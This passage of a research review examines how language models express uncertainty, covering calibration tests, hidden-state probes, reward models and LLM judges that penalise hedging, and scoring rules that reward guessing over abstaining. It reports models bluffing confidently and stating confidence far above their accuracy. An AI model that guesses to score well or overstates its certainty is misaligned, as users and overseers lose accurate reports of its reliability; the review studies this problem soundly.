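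These question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, and the researchers decided to compare them on difficulty only after seeing the results. Their other test, LifeEval, varies the difficulty while keeping the task the same. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from American life tables. The difficulty ranges from easy, such as guessing to within 20 years for a man who has reached 80, to nearly impossible, such as guessing to within one year for a man of 25.

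| Margin allowed | Stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The actual probability fell by 82 points from the widest margin to the narrowest, while the stated confidence fell by only 46. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It can arise without any particular bias toward certainty, because confidence that follows accuracy only roughly will fall too little when questions get harder and rise too little when they get easier. The same person or model will then look overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one, so a high overconfidence score on a difficult benchmark is weak evidence about how a model behaves on everyday questions.

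LifeEval also separated reasoning models from ordinary chat models more sharply than any other result in the study.

| | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average actual probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between the two | 0.94 | 0.48 |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small chat model, is the extreme case. Its stated confidence hardly changed as the best achievable score fell, so its overconfidence rose by almost exactly one point for every point the score dropped. That confidence averaged 80%, while its guesses had a 53% chance of being right. The overconfidence of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, rose by only about a twentieth of a point for every point the score dropped, because its confidence fell almost as much as the score.

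The reasoning models' near-perfect result may not carry over to other questions. Unlike most questions, LifeEval's state the margin, which shows how difficult they are, and a model that remembers the life tables can calculate the answer. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, found that models recognised the hardest problems as hard, but that their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked how often they solved them. Adding a red herring did the most damage on problems that models had rated easy. Xu and colleagues likewise found their three models less sensitive to difficulty than people are.

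The hard-easy effect also complicates comparisons between models, because the same questions are harder for a weaker model. If two models express similar confidence, the weaker one will be more overconfident even if both are equally good at recognizing their own mistakes. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in 24,000 trials, the worst-performing of four models were the most overconfident, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was better calibrated and sometimes appropriately underconfident. The hard-easy effect could explain this more simply than the Dunning-Kruger effect, the idea that unskilled people overrate themselves because they can't see their own mistakes.

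All of these ratings are numbers. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 replies in which a model wrote "maybe" or "I'm not sure" because they had no rule for scoring them. They also kept only questions that every model answered in a usable format, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles.

### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

Models do no better in studies that score the wording itself. In tests by Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) and Liu and colleagues (2025), most scores on cMFG, the binned measure of faithfulness, were between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model can score in this range even if its wording never varies with its internal confidence.

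cMFG interprets hedges as people do, but a model might use them differently. If it reliably said "perhaps" for answers it was quite sure of, a developer could still translate its wording. In May 2026, Liu and Cohan tested this possibility with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They told the models to use a marker when uncertain, so their results describe how models hedge on request, not how often they hedge unprompted.

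If each model has its own way of expressing doubt, its markers should at least keep the same order from one dataset to the next. Most models had a rank correlation of 0.68 or more between datasets when the absence of a hedge was counted as a marker, but for most models the correlation dropped sharply when it was excluded.

| Model | Rank correlation, all markers | Without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|
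| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |

With occasional exceptions such as Qwen3-1.7B, the only dependable distinction in models' wording is whether they hedge at all. That distinction is some guide to a model's confidence, but "probably" does not reliably reflect more confidence than "possibly".

Greater stability doesn't necessarily make a marker more useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro's markers kept their average meanings across datasets better than any other model's, but their order was unusually unstable, with a rank correlation of 0.32. Both results make sense if its markers all accompany nearly the same internal confidence, and they were much closer together than Gemini 2.5 Flash's. If "I think" and "it's possible" both accompanied about 95% confidence, for example, their meanings would be very stable, but small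 fluctuations would keep changing their order, and a reader couldn't use them to distinguish more confident answers from less confident ones.

Difficulty seems to be one reason the meaning of a marker such as "I think" shifts between subjects. In several models, the internal confidence behind a given marker was higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, with correlations above 0.6. A reader would therefore have to know how good the model is at a topic to interpret the marker.

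### Hesitation in written reasoning

Reasoning models produce far more hesitant language than ordinary chatbots because they write out their working. In June 2026, Gani and colleagues scored this working in seven models. Their results for two of the models show that the tone of the working depends little on success. AIME is a set of competition mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam collects expert-level questions from many fields.

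| Model | Test | Final answers right | Decisiveness of the working |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, 8B version | AIME | 63% | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek R1, 8B version | Humanity's Last Exam | 6% | 0.68 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME | 87% | 0.75 |
| QwQ-32B | Humanity's Last Exam | 11% | 0.55 |

The small DeepSeek model was right only a tenth as often on the expert questions, but its working still sounded about four-fifths as decisive. This comparison is a little unfair because decisiveness is averaged over individual steps, and a failed solution can contain many steps that deserve firm wording. The model's internal confidence, estimated from agreement among repeated continuations, also fell only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.65. Even wording that matched this confidence perfectly would have given readers almost no warning that nineteen in twenty answers were wrong.

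The main results ranged from about 0.64 to 0.78 on cMFG*, the version of the faithfulness score adapted to a model's actual range of confidence. Gani and colleagues then asked whether learning to reason makes wording more faithful. They compared two instruction-tuned models with versions that other researchers had trained further on long solutions written by DeepSeek R1. The results below are for graduate-level science questions and use the estimate of internal confidence based on hidden states.

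| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | cMFG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| After reasoning training | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| After reasoning training | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The retrained models questioned and corrected themselves much more, while their internal confidence rose slightly. They seem to have learned to sound deliberative as a matter of style. Their written reasoning therefore sounded less confident than they were internally, the reverse of the usual problem. The two original models' higher scores don't mean much, though, because cMFG* tends to favor models that are mostly confident and sound it.

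These results give readers no reason to treat a model's expressions of doubt as a sign of care, or to trust its final answer more because of them. The results come from small models trained on mathematics and science, so doubt expressed by a large commercial model might be better founded.

### Separate signals for accuracy and stated confidence

Changing a model's wording can help only if something in its computation distinguishes the answers it is likely to get wrong. If such a signal exists and the wording leaves it out, developers could in principle fix the wording. Several groups have looked for this signal in models' hidden states. Their experiments mostly concern the numerical ratings a model gives when asked, or its choice to decline a question. One studies hedges in the model's answers, but none tests an authoritative tone, added detail or the other implicit cues that readers respond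 to.

At each layer of a model, the hidden state for a token is a list of thousands of numbers, h. Researchers often find that they can estimate some property of the text from a weighted sum of these numbers:

estimate = w · h + b

The weights w define a direction in the space of possible hidden states, and the estimate depends on how far h lies along it. Researchers call this formula a linear probe. They compare two such directions by taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

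Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one probe to estimate how often a model answers a question correctly and another to estimate the confidence it states. For the first, they had the model answer each question 50 times, with no mention of confidence in the prompt. For the second, they asked it only to rate its chance of answering correctly. On new questions for one Qwen model, the first probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy and the second explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

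They conclude that the model has usable information about its accuracy but does not draw on it when rating itself. The 55% supports the first half of that claim well. The probe reads the hidden state just before the answer begins, so it estimates whether the model tends to get the question right, not whether the particular answer it then writes is correct. To decide whether to hedge, a model would need to know how likely it is to get the question right.

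The near-zero cosine is only limited evidence that the two signals are distinct. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. Many of the numbers in h are also correlated, so two probes with quite different weights can still give similar estimates. When Miao and Ungar instead defined each direction by subtracting the average hidden state of low-scoring cases from that of high-scoring ones, the cosine reached 0.26. So the two signals are probably distinct, but their measured separation depends on the method.

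Miao and Ungar then had the model solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same reply. By the second method, the cosine between the direction associated with high ratings and the one associated with accuracy fell as low as −0.63, meaning that the two directions pointed away from each other. They call this "reasoning contamination". It is a problem for chatbots, which normally answer and express confidence in the same reply.

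They also tested whether the confidence direction causes the ratings or only correlates with them. To do this, they steered the model by adding the direction to its hidden states as it wrote. An instruction-tuned Llama model normally rated its confidence at 88% on average. Steering it one way along the direction raised the average to 96%, and steering it the other way lowered it to 11%. The direction came from the base model, so part of what produces the ratings must predate instruction tuning.

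### Parts of the model that inflate ratings

Steering can change a model's confidence rating without showing which parts of the model normally set it. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for those parts in two instruction-tuned models, a Qwen and a Llama with about three billion parameters each. Each model answered a factual question, then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

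The researchers collected wrong answers that had received high ratings. For each, they made a second copy of the conversation, changing only the model's answer to the correct one. They then focused on cases where the model had a weaker preference for high ratings with the correct answer than with its own wrong one. Any part of the computation that differed between the two copies was a candidate cause of this difference.

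The components that seemed most likely to cause the preference for high ratings were a handful in the middle and later layers. Some were attention heads, which move information between tokens, and others were blocks that process each token separately. In the Qwen model, eight of the ten highest-ranked components on one dataset also ranked in the top ten on the other two. Less than 0.6% of the connections between components were enough to reproduce most of the preference, and cutting those connections removed 74% to 79% of it.

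When Zhao and colleagues steered just ten components on a full set of trivia questions, the calibration error of the ratings fell from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama. Gains on multiple-choice questions were smaller. The components therefore strongly influence the ratings, but better calibration alone doesn't mean that the ratings became any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

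The result is also limited because the researchers searched among cases where the truth made ratings fall, and other confident mistakes behaved differently. Still, the same components were responsible for the ratings on different kinds of questions. If the ratings came from checking the facts, one would expect the components to vary more with the subject. The finding fits a general tendency to give high ratings, which post-training may have strengthened.

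### What hedging reflects

The study closest to ordinary wording is by Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. They prompted three open models to answer trivia questions and express any uncertainty, and had a judge model score how much doubt each answer conveyed. To get a direction for hedging, they took the average hidden state before the most doubtful answers and subtracted the average before the least doubtful. Adding this direction made all three models hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. A direction derived from one dataset also worked on two others.

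How much a model hedged was only moderately related to its internal uncertainty, as estimated from how much its repeated answers differed in meaning. The correlation averaged 0.34 across datasets for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.28 for Mistral 7B. The true relationship may be somewhat closer, because this method counts a model that always replies "I don't know" as certain. Its replies express great doubt, but they all agree. Llama's correlation was lowest, at 0.05, on the dataset where it declined to answer 43% of the questions.

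Hedges also contained information that repeated sampling missed. For Qwen2.5 7B on one dataset of little-known facts, the doubt in its wording identified false answers with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.53 for disagreement among its sampled answers. For Llama on TriviaQA, disagreement did better (0.79 against 0.72). Ji and colleagues usually got the best results by combining the two. A model's hedges are therefore informative when it has been told that hedging is welcome, and the more serious problem is that it seldom hedges without being asked.

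### Whether models act on their confidence

A signal that researchers can extract with a probe may play no part in what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this by letting models decline to answer. They first had four models answer 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each, and estimated confidence from the probability of the chosen option. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for declining.

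GPT-4o's confidence, as measured in the first round, was by far the best predictor of which questions it declined in the second. Confidence had about ten times the effect of a question's general difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant information. GPT-4o was as likely to decline as to answer when its confidence was about 77%.

To show that a model's confidence causes its choice to answer or decline, Kumaran and colleagues altered the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. The model normally declined 28% of questions, but it declined 66.5% when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. Most of the effect came through changes in the probabilities of the answer options, as one would expect if the model declines when no option has a high enough probability.

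This is good evidence that models use internal confidence, but GPT-4o used it badly. In the first round it got 637 questions right and 363 wrong. With the option to decline, it got 300 right and 134 wrong, so it avoided 229 wrong answers but lost 337 right ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 64% to 69%. Its output probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its decisions to decline did, with an AUC of 0.90 in the researchers' calibration test, so declining the least confident answers should have raised accuracy a good deal further. The researchers may have made things worse by suggesting in the prompt that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

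The researchers also asked the models to rate their confidence in words, from "no chance" to "almost certain". These ratings were worse than output probabilities at identifying correct answers. But in all four models, they helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities.

A model's internal signal of whether its answer is right can also be weak. A probe of Gemma's hidden states just before it answered predicted which answers would be right with an AUC of only 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. The probabilities of its chosen options did about as well, at 0.62. On questions like these, wording that conveyed everything the researchers could find inside Gemma would have let readers pick out the right answers only slightly better than chance.

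## Why training rewards confident wording

A model's computation contains at least some information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong, but its wording conveys little of this information. One explanation is that training rewards confident wording. People who compare answers rate hedged ones lower, reward models learn to do the same, and most tests that developers use to measure progress give no credit for saying "I don't know". The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

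### From hedges to strengtheners

Zhou and colleagues tested models at different stages of training with the prompts from their survey of chatbots. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and a version with supervised tuning both used more hedges than strengtheners, but a version with RLHF used more strengtheners. The Llama 2 base models and their chat versions differed in the same way.

Comparing finished models cannot isolate the effect of RLHF, although the timing suggests it is the cause. Developers can change the data and much else between releases, and the Llama 2 chat models had gone through both supervised tuning and RLHF, so it is unclear from them which of the two made the difference.

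Instruction tuning changes a model's output probabilities as well as its wording. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their instruction-tuned versions 22,267 factual questions. They counted an answer as near-certain if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. In a calibrated model, no more than about 5% of such answers should be wrong. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

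| Model | Near-certain answers, base | Wrong | Near-certain answers, tuned | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2,475 | 3.9% | 5,499 | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,935 | 2.6% | 6,908 | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,444 | 2.6% | 5,592 | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1,746 | 3.2% | 5,326 | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2,831 | 3.7% | 8,788 | 23.5% |

Huang and colleagues emphasize that tuning multiplied the number of near-certain errors by 10 to 35. Part of that increase came from the tuned models giving two to four times as many near-certain answers overall. The error rates in the table are a fairer measure, and they still rose three- to tenfold.

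The researchers also sampled ten more answers to each question that tuned models had answered wrongly with near-certainty, and the models repeated the same false answer in 68% of cases. Tuning can therefore make a model more confident internally as well as in its wording.

### What raters mark down

Zhou and colleagues tested whether human preferences could explain the shift in wording by examining four public datasets that record which of two responses raters chose. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners.

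The researchers conclude that raters are biased against doubt rather than in favour of certainty. If raters liked certainty itself, strengtheners should have been more common in the texts they chose. A model trained on these choices would learn mainly to leave out hedges, and readers take plain statements as confident even without strengtheners.

These differences are small, though, and they are only correlations. In the researchers' own survey of chatbots, answers with hedges were wrong more often than answers with strengtheners, so a rater who cared only about accuracy would also reject hedged answers more often.

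An earlier study, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), deals with this problem by deliberately varying the tone. Models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under a hidden instruction to be cautious and uncertain, or to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". One group of crowdworkers marked errors, another rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive the text sounded. Because the instruction might change the facts as well as the tone, the researchers checked 300 responses themselves for each type of error.

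Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more when the text was assertive. They reported more errors in cautious text than in text written with no instruction about tone, although the researchers found fewer. They were therefore penalizing text that was more accurate by the researchers' count. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

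The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of this comparison, but they separately estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall quality score that raters gave a response. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Training a model towards such scores would penalise a false answer less than a refusal.

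Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, which could mean that assertive wording made people think more highly of a response or that good responses sounded more assertive. The researchers found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of quality. They rightly call this evidence preliminary, since the models differ in many other ways.

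### How reward models score a hedge

Raters' preferences reach the language model through a reward model. Researchers can isolate the effect of wording more easily in the reward model than in raters, because they can change an answer's wording and nothing else. Zhou and colleagues gave an open reward model questions about the capitals of countries, each followed by the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged openings scored −1.86.

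Developers usually train a reward model so that the difference between two scores gives the probability that a rater would choose the first response:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

By this formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain openings and hedges corresponds to a probability above 99%, and the gap of 2.68 between strengtheners and hedges to about 94%. The human preferences in the datasets were much weaker. Openings with no answer attached are unusual inputs, so these probabilities may overstate how strongly the model would favor one full reply over another. Even so, a reward model can evidently turn a slight tendency in its training data into a heavy penalty for hedging.

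*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) describes a similar test in which researchers attached different numerical confidence scores to identical responses. Reward models favoured the version with the higher score, whether raters had chosen or rejected the response.

The bias has outlasted that generation of reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the reward model that Zhou's team had used and four newer ones, including the leader on a standard ranking of reward models. They compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...", using both right and wrong answers. A sensible reward model would rank the four combinations in this order:

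right, plain ≥ right, hedged ≥ wrong, hedged ≥ wrong, plain

All five models usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. Hedging a correct answer also reduced how often they ranked it above a wrong one, by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues also recorded whether each reward model scored the correct answer to a question above the wrong ones. They then added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the correct answer and checked which label the model scored highest. Ideally, a reward model would favour "high" on the questions it got right and a lower label on those it got wrong. But the favoured label was only weakly related to whether the model got the question right. The correlation was at most 0.35, and it was practically zero for the older model.

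The preference for plain wording seems to be fairly simple in these reward models. The researchers found the direction in a model's hidden states that separates hedged answers from plain ones, and removed it before the model computed its score. Afterwards, the models tended to favour plain wording when they ranked the answers correctly and hedged wording when they did not. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%, so the penalty on hedges had apparently not helped them recognize good answers.

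Reward models differ in how they treat length. The older reward model favoured correct answers that another model had padded from about 170 words to about 480. Several of the newer ones did the opposite because their developers had trained them to resist padding, and they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias at a time can shift training pressure onto another. For example, a developer who stops rewarding length may get short answers that sound just as confident.

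### When language models do the judging

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, to score finished models and to create preference data. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests whether these judges can ignore hedges when they are supposed to check only correctness. Each judge received a question, a list of accepted answers and a reply. The table shows the share of GPT-4's correct replies that each judge accepted.

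| Judge | Plain | With strengthener | With hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Most judges, though not GPT-4 Turbo, accepted plain replies most often and hedged ones least often, the same order that Zhou's team had found in a reward model. Larger judges were generally more robust, but GPT-4o still rejected 19 more correct replies per hundred because of a hedge, even though it was given the right answer.

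A bias of this size can reverse a comparison between models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the stronger of two OpenAI models won 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added hedges to its responses, it won 22.8%.

Nine human judges took a similar test with the same kind of answer key. They were right 87.3% of the time on plain replies and 87.0% on hedged ones. This result is compatible with the findings of Hosking and colleagues, because their raters had to find the errors themselves. People can evidently disregard tone when they have the answer, but chatbot users and the raters who produce preference data often don't have it.

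Later tests have found similar biases in other settings. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scored job interview answers, giving hedged ones an average of 2.61 and confident ones 3.28. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes assertiveness among the 12 biases in its benchmark. Even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of them.

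A judge's instructions can instead favor wording that matches how reliable a response is. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a paper on producing preference data, includes a scoring guide for judging whether a response's confidence matches its correctness. The guide lists hedges such as "probably", treats their absence as confidence, and gives its best rating to responses that are either correct and confident or precise about where they might be wrong. Training on these ratings would reward a model for hedging its doubtful claims. But the judge can apply the guide only if it can identify which claims are wrong, and a judge biased against hedges may still mark them down.

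### Why guessing pays on tests

A scoring rule that gives no credit for admitting ignorance can encourage bluffing, even when the judge is perfectly fair. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam that awards one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. The average score for a guess equals its chance of being right, so a guess with a 30% chance earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Abstaining therefore never does better on average, however small the chance of being right.

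Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one says "I don't know" and the other guesses, with a 30% chance of being right each time. If only correct answers earn points, the honest model scores 60 and the guesser scores 72 on average, even though it also gives users about 28 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine scored answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers with a scoring guide that allows partial credit, but admitting ignorance may still score lower than a passable answer containing false claims.

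Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but its formula yields 3.) A guess with a 30% chance of being right now earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model should abstain. The guesser in the example would score 60 + 12 − 28 × 3 = −12, while the honest model would still score 60.

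The argument explains why a model would guess instead of abstaining, but not why the guess should sound sure. "I'm not certain, but I think it's Nouakchott" contains the right answer and ought to earn the full point, so right-or-wrong scoring doesn't penalize hedging.

The scoring rule already rewards guessing, and a judge biased against hedging also rewards sounding certain. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right, and GPT-4o judges its answer at the rates that the 2024 test found for GPT-4's replies. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of correct plain replies and 17.9% of incorrect ones, so a plain guess would earn about 0.40 points on average. When the replies included a hedge, it accepted 73.7% of correct ones and 11.4% of incorrect ones, so a hedged guess would earn about 0.30.

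This matters for training only if developers tune their models to do well on such tests. They have an obvious commercial reason to, but Kalai and colleagues infer this pressure rather than measure it. Still, developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the technical reports for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All the reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration.

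### Higher confidence in the model's own answers

Instruction tuning also teaches a model to take part in a conversation, in which special markers separate the user's messages from the model's replies. A base model has no such role. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that a model expresses more confidence in an answer when it appears as the model's own reply than when the same answer appears in the user's message.

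They tested six open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, on multiple-choice questions. They presented each question's four options twice, once as the model's reply and once as part of the user's message, and measured the model's confidence in three ways. They then repeated the test with GPT-5.2. The table shows how much higher the average confidence and the calibration error (ECE) were when the answer appeared as the model's reply.

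| Measure of confidence | Confidence, six models | ECE, six models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of calling the answer true | +15.8 points | +0.098 | +7.6 points | +0.077 |
| Percentage | +18.1 points | +0.179 | +11.2 points | +0.087 |
| Scale from "very low" to "very high" | +26.8 points | +0.261 | +22.2 points | +0.113 |

This suggests that a developer can easily get a better-calibrated confidence rating by presenting the model's answer as something the user wrote and asking how likely it is to be right. On the verbal scale, this reduced the calibration error of the six models by an average of 0.26, which the paper reports as an improvement of "up to 26%". Qwen3 30B's error fell by 0.44, while Llama 3.1 70B's hardly changed.

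The test overstates how well the remedy would work in ordinary use. Only one of the four options is right, so three-quarters of the answers the models rated were wrong, and anything that lowered their confidence in every answer would have improved their calibration. In ordinary use, a model rates only the answer it has chosen. The instruction-tuned models chose the right option between 58% and 83% of the time, which leaves much less excess confidence to remove. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made the same questions open-ended, the average improvement was smaller, between 0.06 and 0.18 depending on the measure. They report no separate test of discrimination, so it is unclear whether the lower ratings distinguish wrong answers from right ones any better.

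The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for it, since it would otherwise have given a different one. This is partly reasonable, because a person who remembers answering "Port Vila" can infer that they had some grounds for it. But the researchers had written most of these answers themselves and presented them as the model's, and the confidence it assigned to the four options of a single question added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure. Even when the answers were in the user's message, the total was at least 135%.

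Both relevant papers suggest more certainty than there is about how much of the damage comes from the conversational format and how much from the tuning itself. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran tuned models with and without the markers that separate the turns of a conversation. Tuning alone raised the calibration error of the models' answer probabilities by 0.131 on average, and the markers added only 0.027.

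Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison with open-ended questions. They also attribute most of the effect to tuning, but in their counts the chat format accounts for about half of the increase in near-certain errors or more. Mistral 7B made 63 such errors as a base model, 1,630 as a tuned model in its chat format, and 864 as a tuned model without that format. Removing the format eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral 7B, about two-thirds for Qwen3 8B, and 85% for Llama 3 8B. Tuning is a cause in both studies, since the tuned models did worse than the base models even without the format, but people nearly always use tuned models in the chat format, which makes the problem worse.

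### Whether pretraining already discourages doubt

A rival explanation is that confident wording originates in pretraining. Much of the pretraining text comes from people who know their subject, or at least write as if they do, and people rarely publish a page to say they don't know something. Zhou and colleagues themselves note that pretraining relies largely on written text from the internet, whereas linguists have long studied hedging in speech. They suggest adding podcasts, news transcripts and ordinary conversations so that models learn a wider range of expressions.

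Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) provide some evidence for this account in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*. They traced models' stated confidence scores to training data, mainly using OLMo, a family of open models with published data. For each answer, they retrieved ten training texts resembling the question and answer, and ten resembling the request for a confidence score. They then estimated how strongly each text would have pushed the model towards the score it gave.

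If a model's confidence rested on what it had learned about the subject, texts on the subject should have had more influence than texts that merely mentioned confidence. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, texts on the subject were more influential in only 78 comparisons for every 100 in which the other texts were, and more than half of the single most influential texts were pretraining texts that merely mentioned confidence. This model may have learned partly from pretraining how people express confidence, without learning when that confidence is justified. In the 7-billion-parameter version, however, texts on the subject were more influential in 142 comparisons for every 100 in which the other texts were. Which stage of training mattered more also varied between models.

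Xia and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of a single text's influence are noisy. They also studied scores between 0 and 1, which may arise differently from the hedges in ordinary answers. The steering experiments on Llama agree with their results, since a direction taken from the base model could raise or lower the tuned model's ratings.

The main evidence against the rival account, that pretraining teaches models to avoid doubt, is that base models used more hedges than strengtheners. The balance reversed only in models with RLHF. Base models' probabilities also tend to be well calibrated. In tests by Huang and colleagues, their calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.10 before tuning and between 0.26 and 0.40 after.

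But comparing hedges with strengtheners leaves out plain statements, which contain neither. A base model could hedge more often than it uses strengtheners and still state most of its answers plainly. The comparison is therefore evidence against the idea that pretraining makes models emphatic, but it is little evidence about whether pretraining makes them omit doubt. Most plausibly, pretraining supplies both the plain statements and the hedges, and later training selects against the hedges.

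### Experiments that change the training

The most direct way to test whether training causes overconfidence is to train the same model in different ways. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) does this with three small models, varying only the reward. A reward for correctness alone left Qwen 2.5 3B overconfident, while rewards based on the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between confidence and outcome, left it well calibrated. The other two models mostly followed the same trend.

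The arithmetic explains why. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model gives its confidence as c, the expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is smallest when c equals p. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, claiming 90% confidence costs 0.57 on average and claiming 30% costs 0.21. A reward for correctness alone is the same whatever confidence the model claims, so nothing holds the claim down. This is the closest thing to a direct test of Kalai and colleagues' argument, because here the scoring rule is the training signal.

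Training on preferences can inflate confidence even without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, making the chosen one more probable and the rejected one less so. If m is the margin by which training has favoured the chosen response, the loss that DPO tries to reduce is

loss = log(1 + e^−m)

The loss is 0.13 when the margin m is 2, 0.02 when m is 4 and 0.002 when m is 6. It never reaches zero, so the model can always lower it a little by widening the margin, whether or not it has information that supports the preferred answer. When Huang and colleagues capped the margin according to the model's uncertainty, Mistral 7B made up to 35% fewer errors with near certainty than it did with standard DPO.

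*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods using the same model, Qwen3 4B, and the same data. Supervised tuning produced good calibration, while DPO and reinforcement learning made it worse. The DPO result may not apply to ordinary preference data, because the rejected response in each pair for trivia and mathematics questions was an empty string. The model was therefore learning to prefer any answer to none, which is closer to the pressure from right-or-wrong tests than to a rater's choice between two written answers.

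These experiments show that the training objective can cause overconfidence in a model's probabilities or stated scores. There is also causal evidence that wording alone changes how reward models and automated judges score an answer, and that assertive instructions change how many errors human raters notice. The evidence is weakest for the link between raters' preferences and the missing hedges. Zhou and colleagues compared preference data that differed in more than wording, and the finished models they compared differed in more than RLHF. Fein and colleagues did not test whether a model trained with their biased reward models would pick up the bias. An experiment could settle this by training two copies of a model on the same preference data, correcting the penalty on hedges for only one of them, and counting the hedges in their answers to ordinary questions.

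## Training a model against a simulated listener

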